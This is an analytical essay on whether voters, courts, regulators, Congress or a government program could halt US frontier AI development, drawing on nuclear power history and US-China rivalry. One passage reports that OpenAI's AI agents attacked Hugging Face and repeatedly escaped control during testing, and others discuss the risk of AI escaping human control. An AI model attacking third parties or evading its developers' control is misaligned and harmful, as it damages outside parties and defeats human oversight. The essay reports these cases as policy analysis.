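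Most Americans favor caution when pollsters ask about AI's pace. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In a Future of Life Institute survey published that October, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its wording may have been biased, but Gallup also found that most people favored caution.

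Data centers are unpopular too. Whalen cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which only 11% would support an AI data center in their own community, and TechRadar reports that 59% would oppose one. The remaining 30% or so may have no firm view.

It is less clear that voters care more about AI than about other issues. When Gallup asked people in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI. The issue had become much more prominent by November 2026, when 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll that Whalen cites called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

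That figure is high, but voters could call several issues major factors, so it doesn't show where AI ranked against prices or immigration. It also combines AI with data centers, so someone angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. The figure also doesn't show which candidate the issue helped. An analysis by The Daily Yonder, a rural news outlet, found that local data centers had a mixed effect on how rural counties voted.

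The local measures are better evidence that people will act, because voters had to turn out and vote on that specific question. But American voters have not yet been able to vote on whether companies may train stronger models. Those who want AI to slow down have had to vote on data centers instead, alongside neighbors who would accept the same data center elsewhere.

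## Can licensing rules and courts stop a private industry?

Licensing rules and lawsuits helped keep American utilities from starting new nuclear power plants for more than thirty years. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than a bomb program is, because private companies built most of the plants to sell electricity at a profit. But utilities needed a federal license to run a plant, while developers in the United States need no general license to train a frontier model. Regulators can still stop AI products that need permits. Courts could in principle stop a developer, but in most lawsuits so far, plaintiffs have asked for money or safer practices.

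### How the approvals piled up

American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants through 1974, only 15 from 1975 to 1977, and none after that, as Delmas and Heiman (2001) report in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*. Between 1970 and 1989, utilities canceled 134 plants after spending more than $15 billion on them. Most of the plants already running stayed open, and the country still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power.

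A utility needed one federal permit to build a plant and a separate federal license to run it. Many states also required the utility to show that the electricity was needed, local governments controlled land use, and a state commission set the price the utility could charge. A utility could spend ten years and billions of dollars before it knew whether it could sell any electricity from the plant.

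Delmas and Heiman explain the decline with a scale much like Tsebelis's. Congress tolerates a range of nuclear policies, and judges can move policy within that range without Congress overruling them. Until about 1971 Congress was united behind nuclear power, so the range was narrow and a hostile judge could change little. Then public opinion shifted and Congress split, which widened the range. Judges, now more sympathetic to opponents, could impose much stricter rules. A divided Congress protects AI companies from new laws, but it hurt nuclear companies because they already needed approvals that opponents could challenge.

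Opponents could do damage without winning their cases. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion for a finished plant at 12% interest. Two years of hearings add about $500 million to its debt while the plant sells no electricity. Investors demanded higher returns because of this risk.

France had strong antinuclear groups too, but its courts gave them almost no way to challenge a plant, and its ministries and governing party usually agreed with each other. France canceled only two plants and eventually got more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power.

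### Why did Japan keep building?

Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth compared the American and Japanese industries in a 1995 book chapter. Economists had blamed the American decline on construction costs, and the three wanted to know why those costs were so high. Wikisum's *Cohen, McCubbins, and Rosenbluth*, a set of student notes on the chapter, says they attributed the costs to veto players. An American utility had to satisfy many state and federal officials, each of whom had different voters to please and could ask for another study. Japan had only one veto player by their count, the long-governing Liberal Democratic Party.

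Japan's ruling party could promise at the start of a project not to change course before it was finished, but no American official could promise that on behalf of all the others. Japanese regulators also let utilities charge customers for a plant while it was under construction, which many American states restricted or forbade. American utilities therefore carried more of the cost until a plant opened, and lost more if it never did.

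Hymans counted three veto players in Japan, later rising to six, so he would disagree that there was only one. If he is right, the number of veto players can't be the whole explanation. Most of Japan's veto players wanted reactors. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plant Siting* describes the view, which it attributes partly to Cohen and her colleagues, that closed procedures kept Japanese opponents from slowing the government's plans. American opponents could use lawsuits, rate hearings and state politics. Other researchers credit a supposedly passive Japanese political culture, but that explanation fits badly with towns like Maki, where voters blocked a plant.

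### California's moratorium

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste. Legislators were partly trying to head off Proposition 15, a stricter measure on that June's ballot, which voters then rejected by about two to one. The threat of that vote helped California's opponents of nuclear power get a moratorium, whereas the Swiss opponents of the bomb gained nothing from the votes they lost.

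The law blocked new plants unless their supporters obtained an official finding about waste, and the federal government has still not opened a permanent disposal site. The moratorium did not apply to plants already under construction, and the two reactors at Diablo Canyon began commercial operation in 1985 and 1986.

Pacific Gas and Electric, a private utility, argued that federal law overrode the moratorium. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices held that the federal government had sole control over radiation safety, but that states could still decide whether they needed more electricity and what it should cost. California said that a backlog of waste could force plants to close and leave customers to cover the cost. The Court accepted this economic reason and declined to look for a hidden motive.

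States now have more freedom to regulate AI than California had with nuclear safety, because Congress has not reserved AI regulation for the federal government. If it did, a state rule about electricity prices might survive where a rule about dangerous models would not, depending on how Congress worded the law. But a company can train a model in Texas and sell it to Californians, whereas a nuclear plant has to be connected to its customers by power lines.

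### A finished plant on Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) conceived its Shoreham nuclear plant in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late and more than 80 times over budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. By then the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would not license a plant without a tested evacuation plan. Local officials typically took part in the tests, but Suffolk County refused, as White House lawyer Roberts (1986) told his superior in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*. The county asked the NRC to drop the case, arguing that the necessary emergency preparations did not exist and never would.

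Federal law gave the county no formal veto over reactors, but the county could block Shoreham because meeting the NRC's rule required its help. The NRC removed that obstacle in late 1987 by letting utilities write evacuation plans that assumed officials would cooperate in a real emergency. In 1989 it cleared Shoreham to run at full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*.

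LILCO closed the plant anyway, because New York State had another way to stop it. A 1986 law had created a public authority that could buy the company's shares or assets and shut Shoreham down, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*. Time reported that the state had also prepared a $7.8 billion bid for the entire utility. LILCO eventually gave up the plant for $1 and a decade of annual rate increases. The state could offer this because it regulated electricity prices. Customers therefore paid for much of the plant, which LILCO said had cost $5.6 billion.

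Shoreham shows that local opponents can stop a finished private project, even after the federal government has overruled them, if their state is willing to pay. Stopping a frontier AI developer this way would take far more money. Adjusted for inflation, $7.8 billion is about what the four largest AI spenders now invest in ten days. The state would also still have to deal with the other developers.

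### Austria's vote on Zwentendorf

Austria also refused to open a finished plant, but this one was publicly owned. The national electricity company and several state-level companies had built the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. On November 5, 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected opening it, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Parliament then passed a law that kept it closed.

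Some of those votes probably had little to do with reactors. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no. He stayed in office, and his party won a larger majority the next year.

New York had to bargain with a company, while public bodies owned the Austrian plant, Zwentendorf, and the public bore the loss. Zwentendorf was also Austria's only nuclear power plant, so one refusal ended the industry there. No single refusal could end the AI industry in the United States.

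### Rising costs and falling demand

Delmas and Heiman accept that high construction costs and weak demand for electricity, as well as licensing, contributed to the decline of American nuclear power between 1972 and 1982. Before the 1973 oil crisis, demand had grown by about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years. Afterward, growth was closer to 2.5% a year, a rate that would increase demand by only 28% in ten years. Utilities that had ordered enough plants to meet doubled demand now had too many on order. They also canceled some coal plants, even though these needed no nuclear license.

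Orders had collapsed before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, so the accident can't have been the cause. It did lead to stricter rules, which made unfinished plants more expensive.

The effect of costs is harder to separate from that of licensing, because hearings, redesigns and delays all cost money. France also suffered from the oil crisis but kept building nuclear plants, partly because its government wanted to import less oil. Weak demand probably explains why American orders fell so suddenly, and the difficulty of getting approvals helps explain why so many half-built plants never opened.

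AI companies are in a different market. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, which suggests that the industry's demand for compute is still growing quickly. A developer with customers waiting could tolerate delays that would have led a utility with surplus electricity to give up. Opponents of AI therefore can't count on licensing alone to have the effect it had on nuclear power in the 1970s.

### What AI developers need permission for

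| Approval | Nuclear plant around 1980 | Frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To begin | Federal construction permit | None for training, though a new data center needs state and local permits |
| To operate or sell | Federal operating license | None that the law requires, though the administration informally reviews new models |
| Need | Many states had to agree that they needed the electricity | None |
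| Price | State commission set it | None |
| Accidents | Tested evacuation plan | Some states require a published safety plan, but no official has to approve it |

Congress could require a license for training runs, as some of the December bills would for releases. Until it does, officials cannot stop a training run by withholding approval, because none is required.

AI development also moves faster than nuclear construction. A nuclear plant took 4 to 16 years to build, during which the rules could change several times, and its owner could not convert it to another use. A developer can train a model in months, before a court has decided much. Data centers fall in between, because they take a year or more to build but their owners can rent out the computers or use them for other work.

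### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless cars need permits in California. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from all freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

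The DMV could act without a vote or a lawsuit because it had issued the permits and could change them. It restricted testing as well as paid rides (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so the order also limits how Waymo develops its cars. The DMV doesn't have to do anything to keep the ban going, because it will stay in force until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems (Focal News, *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards*, 2026).

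The order had effects outside California too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every market. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though Potter and Paoletto put the total number of areas at 15. Its cars kept running on city streets, so Waymo lost some routes but stayed in business.

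In a more serious earlier case, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. The suspension was probably one of several causes, but it did not end driverless cars in general, as Waymo expanded in the meantime.

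Regulators can sometimes stop an AI product that needs no permit. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about a month later with new privacy controls. Neither this order nor the DMV's stopped anyone from training a better general-purpose model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

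On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because hundreds of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, over two and a half days in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI had removed safeguards while testing models that it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

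California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large) and of misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of improper gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The size of the fines depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. OpenAI could keep training models if it could pay the fines.

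An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could stop some development. A judge could bar OpenAI from testing models with strong hacking abilities until it showed that it could contain them, which might delay its next model by months. But California objects to testing without proper safeguards, not to building AI, and it praises AI's potential in its complaint. If California won, the judge would most likely order better isolation and monitoring.

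OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The remedy would also be limited, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic. California would have to sue them separately or hope that they changed their practices to avoid a suit.

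Such cases can also be very slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000. It and other California governments won a public nuisance judgment, but the case did not end until 2019, with a $305 million settlement. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state would first have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win and that waiting would do harm.

Other suits against AI companies concern how people use chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking civil penalties and limits on collecting young children's data (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kentucky wants a permanent injunction and the profits of Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). A woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions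 has asked a court to stop it from providing therapy (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If the plaintiffs win, the companies could have to remove features and pay large sums. That could ruin a small company whose only product is a chatbot, but the large developers would still be free to train new models.

### Copyright

Authors and publishers have come closer to threatening the models themselves. American law lets a court order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright, and in 2023 The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would have to withdraw those models, but it could then train replacements on material it had bought or licensed. That would take some months and a great deal of money.

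Damages could be the bigger danger. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. For about 480,000 books, the maximum would be $72 billion, more than a year of Anthropic's revenue even at its 2026 rate.

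Anthropic instead settled for $1.5 billion, about eight days of revenue at that rate. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The authors also had a reason to settle, since a bankrupt company could not have paid them. Copyright owners usually want a share of the money from AI, so they are unreliable allies for anyone who wants to halt its development.

A lawsuit can still put a small developer out of business. Ross Intelligence, which made an AI tool for legal research, shut down in 2021 because it could not afford to fight a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters. Copyright may therefore leave frontier AI to companies that can afford to settle.

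### Challenges to data center permits

Opponents of data centers can also sue over permits, as opponents of nuclear plants did. In August 2025 a Virginia judge canceled the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centers beside a Civil War battlefield, because Prince William County had not properly announced its hearings. Such a ruling stops a project only at that site, and the county can hold the hearings again, though its board may not approve the project a second time.

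Permit requirements also matter less if nobody enforces them in time. Elon Musk's xAI began running gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024 but did not receive a county air permit for 15 of them until July 2025. The company trained models there throughout that period.

Federal environmental suits are probably less useful to opponents than they were in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission was not taking seriously its new duty to study environmental effects, and the commission had to rewrite its licensing rules. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about such studies. Many data centers need no federal environmental study, because they are on private land and use no federal money.

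## Would a government-run program or rivalry with China change the answer?

If the US government took over frontier AI, Congress might regain the power to end it by refusing to fund it. But that would also require the government to shut out private developers and do the work in the open. Rivalry with China makes a halt less likely, because people who could block AI development are less willing to do so if they expect a rival to carry on.

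### Plans for public control

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies. Critics replied that the commission had little evidence of a Chinese program to race against.

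By 2026 people were debating public ownership of the AI companies. Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, payable in stock. The government would vote its shares and hold as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block decisions, and a public fund would pay every American. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, called for a government takeover if investors lost faith in the two companies. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

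Some executives have raised the possibility of government-run AI. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman wondering whether artificial general intelligence would be better as a government project. The head of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, warned that an industry that took people's jobs and let down the armed forces would be nationalized.

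Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and share stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. He argues that competing companies find out by trial which ideas work, whereas officials would have to choose the companies and technical methods in advance. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. He mainly fears that state control would make the industry stagnate, but someone who wanted a halt might see that as a reason to support state control.

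The left was divided too. In Jacobin, *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for going beyond half ownership, while *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objected that AI would remain a weapon against workers whoever owned it.

Donald Trump ruled out nationalization in September but said he "might" take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July.

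| Plan | Who would pay for the work | New way to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the Manhattan Project model | Congress, alongside private investors | Congress could end the public part |
| Half ownership | Customers and investors, as now | Government board members could vote down a project |
| A stake of about 5% | Customers and investors, as now | None |
| Takeover of every frontier developer | Customers, and Congress if the business lost money | The government could close the whole effort |

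### Could Congress cancel it?

Congress has canceled a prestigious program during a race with other countries. In the 1960s the government paid most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner at Boeing. The Soviet Union and a British-French partnership had both flown theirs by 1969. In March 1971, after complaints about cost and noise, Congress cut off the funding, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. Boeing gave up the aircraft because no private investor would replace the government.

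Canceling the commission's program would do little to stop the development of advanced AI. Like the Genesis Mission, the program would only add public money to a private industry that could carry on without it. With multi-year contracts, Congress would also have fewer chances to refuse funding.

A takeover would restore Congress's power to halt development by withholding money only if it covered every developer and the law forbade new ones, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in effect did for fissionable material. Even then, the program might not need money from Congress each year. A public corporation with Anthropic's income could pay many of its own bills, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, covers its costs by selling electricity. Congress could require the corporation to hand over its income and ask for it back, but only by writing that into the law.

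Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan would apply in a different situation, when the companies could no longer raise money. A government rescue would override investors' refusal to fund them. Congress would then have to cover the losses, so its members could end the work by doing nothing. But they might be unwilling to, since they would just have voted to save it.

Half ownership would put a veto player inside each company. If the government's directors all opposed a large training project, the board would tie and the motion would normally fail. But if the president chose those directors, the White House would control the veto, and a president who wanted faster AI would not use it. The payments to the public would also give voters a reason to want the companies to grow. Bernie Sanders's model is Alaska, which has paid its residents out of oil revenue for decades and does not want less drilling.

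### How to hide a program from Congress

The Washington Times (2024) described the original Manhattan Project, the commission's model, as a secret crash project. Secrecy matters because legislators can't refuse to fund a project they don't know about.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and the army hid the spending within larger budget items. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about some of the project's plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop inquiring, and Truman agreed. The next year Stimson told a handful of congressional leaders about the project, and they agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to other members. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

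Britain used secrecy to bypass its own economic ministers in peacetime. In 1946 Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, another senior economic minister, objected to the cost of atomic plants. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, he used a committee of six ministers that excluded them both. Parliament found out sixteen months later, from a minister's short answer to a question. The Swiss finance department and the Australian Treasury could resist their countries' programs partly because they had not been excluded from the decisions.

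American law still allows something similar. For the most sensitive military programs, the defense secretary can withhold the usual reports to Congress and inform only eight people, the chairs and senior minority members of four defense panels. They could object in private, and a chair who controls spending can badly damage a program, but they couldn't argue their case publicly as Inga Thorsson's women's federation did in Sweden.

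An AI program would be harder to hide than the atomic bomb program was because it would cost so much more. Matching what the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026 would cost about two-thirds as much as the defense budget that senators recommended for 2027. A single one-gigawatt data center, with its chips, costs nearly half as much as the United States spent on all its intelligence agencies in fiscal 2024. The data center would also show up in satellite pictures and on the local power grid.

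The government could hide the work inside a data center even though everyone can see the building. It could rent computers from a cloud company and classify the models, the test results and any accidents. Legislators would then know roughly how much they were spending, but not whether the program had become dangerous enough to cancel. For anyone hoping to use the budget to stop AI, this may be worse than the present situation, because at least some companies now publish their failures.

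### Would anyone stop while China continues?

After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

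The argument changes what the people at the veto points want, but it leaves the veto points in place. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, a senator might want 8 if China were stopping too and only 3 if it weren't. At 3, the senator would prefer the status quo to a halt, and a few such senators could be enough to defeat the halt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument with game theory. In its model, two states each choose to race for superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, a figure taken from surveys of researchers, and losing control would be catastrophic for both states.

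In a simplified version with two equally capable states, reaching advanced AI first and safely is worth 1, and coming second is worth 0. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first but runs the 15% risk of catastrophe.

| What a state does | Its payoff if a catastrophe costs 1 | Its payoff if a catastrophe costs 4 |
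|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Pauses while its rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. If a catastrophe is four times as bad, a state should pause if its rival pauses (the switch happens at about 2.3 times). In both cases, a state should race if its rival is racing. So the claim that no leader will stop while China continues still holds in this version, but it doesn't follow that no leader would stop together with China.

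The full model also covers cases where one state is ahead of the other. The two are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A state with a big lead may sensibly pause on its own, but the one behind may then see a chance to overtake it and race. This is awkward for the United States, which is ahead. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks small, though they think it is growing as more people fear losing control of AI. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

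The model treats each state as a single player, which greatly simplifies the United States. Even a president convinced that a joint pause was best would need Congress to bind private developers. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, more than the 60 votes an ordinary bill needs. China's leaders face no opposition party, referendum or independent court, so they could probably impose or abandon a pause more easily.

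Leading powers have occasionally stopped a weapons program without waiting for a rival to do the same. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, and the Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons but secretly built more of them. Nixon could stop first because his officials thought biological weapons had little military use and the country had nuclear weapons anyway, but few officials now think AI is of little use.

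### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials talk about the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the same risks that alarmed researchers at Anthropic. The government's safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

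None of this is an offer to stop. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. It also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. China has some reason for suspicion, because in mid-November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad.

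The two governments have agreed on smaller things. At a September summit in Washington, they promised a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's version.

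At that meeting, President Trump was the one who objected to international rules. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi risks little by calling for cooperation while Trump is refusing it, so Xi's call is weak evidence that China would accept a joint halt. But it makes it harder to claim that China has ruled one out.

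### Pledges and compacts

A country might also calm the race while continuing to develop AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could credibly promise restraint, meaning that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They worry that a rival who expected to be at America's mercy might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. If they are right, staying ahead is less safe than Bessent's argument implies.

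Such a promise is hard to believe if everyone is certain that the United States will soon have overwhelming power. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country much richer and stronger, and a later president may have different aims. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest think reassuring rivals becomes more feasible if they are unsure that AI can give anyone such dominance, or that America would want to abuse it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

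Patell and Guest include war powers among the institutions that the United States might change. If a president needed Congress's consent before using AI against another state, that veto point would give a foreign government more reason to trust the pledge. Nationalization might reduce that trust. Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, even though it is a private company, and they would be more certain of this if the government owned the laboratories.

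On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to make a broader agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact would place new conditions on AI development without halting it, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the United States would not accept a binding version.

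Any agreement to stop would need inspection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether anyone could verify a limit on superintelligence and whether states would tolerate the monitoring, and suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting it. Large groups of chips are easy enough to find, but Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk, points out in *Asterisk* that it is much harder to tell what they are used for.

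### Small states had somewhere to shelter

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia could give up pursuing the bomb without stopping other countries' programs or leaving the West unprotected. Sweden counted on American help even though it had no alliance. Robichaud describes a more explicit bargain, in which allies gave up their nuclear ambitions in return for protection by the United States or the Soviet Union. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might soon be able to build the bomb, but only nine have it today.

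The same pressure did much less to limit the protectors, the United States and the Soviet Union. They still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Arms control slowed the growth of their arsenals, but neither had a stronger ally to rely on if it disarmed.

For AI, a country like Sweden is again in the easier position. It could refuse to build frontier models and buy American ones, much as it once hoped to buy American bombs. It would then depend on a foreign supplier that could raise prices or cut off service, but a veto player there could block domestic development without denying the country the technology. American veto players can't rely on a foreign supplier in the same way, since the other likely supplier of the best models is China.

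On the other hand, a refusal by the leading country would have much more effect than Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, which left the superpowers' arsenals as they were. If the United States stopped, most of the world's leading AI developers would stop too.

### Would the work move abroad?

A halt in the United States would not withdraw models that developers have already released. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the finished files and run them, and no legislature can recall the copies. Their developers promote this partly as a help to cybersecurity teams, who can inspect and modify the models. A laboratory in another country could also train such a model further, using far less compute than it took to make.

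New frontier models would still need a great many chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that most AI chips are in American data centers, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Suppose the American share is 70% and every country's compute doubles each year. If American developers stopped and the rest of the world continued as before, the other countries would have 30% of the total compute. They would take about 21 months to reach the level at which the Americans stopped, and would stay 21 months behind where the world would otherwise have been.

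That is a worthwhile delay, but it depends on who buys the chips that American companies would have bought. If foreign developers bought them all, the gap would shrink to seven or eight months after one year and to about three months after two years. This rough estimate assumes that someone abroad could find the money and electricity, and that scattered developers would be as effective as the American companies. But it shows that trade could largely undo a halt without export controls.

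American companies could move some of the work abroad themselves. They already rent or own data centers in other countries, and a law that applied only to computers on American soil would give them a reason to train their models there. Congress could forbid American companies to train their models anywhere in the world. It could also keep restricting chip exports, although chipmakers would then lose foreign customers as well as domestic ones and would presumably fight the bill. Engineers could still leave to work for foreign employers.

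China would be the least affected by a halt in the United States. It can't legally buy the best American chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of even the second-tier chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to move faster. An American halt might relieve some of the pressure to do so, or it might look like an opportunity to catch up.

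The delay would also be harder to repeat. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and companies automate research, and that nobody knows how many chips, in how many countries, would make restraint impossible. A domestic veto that could stop most of the world's frontier work in 2026 might stop a much smaller share a few years later.
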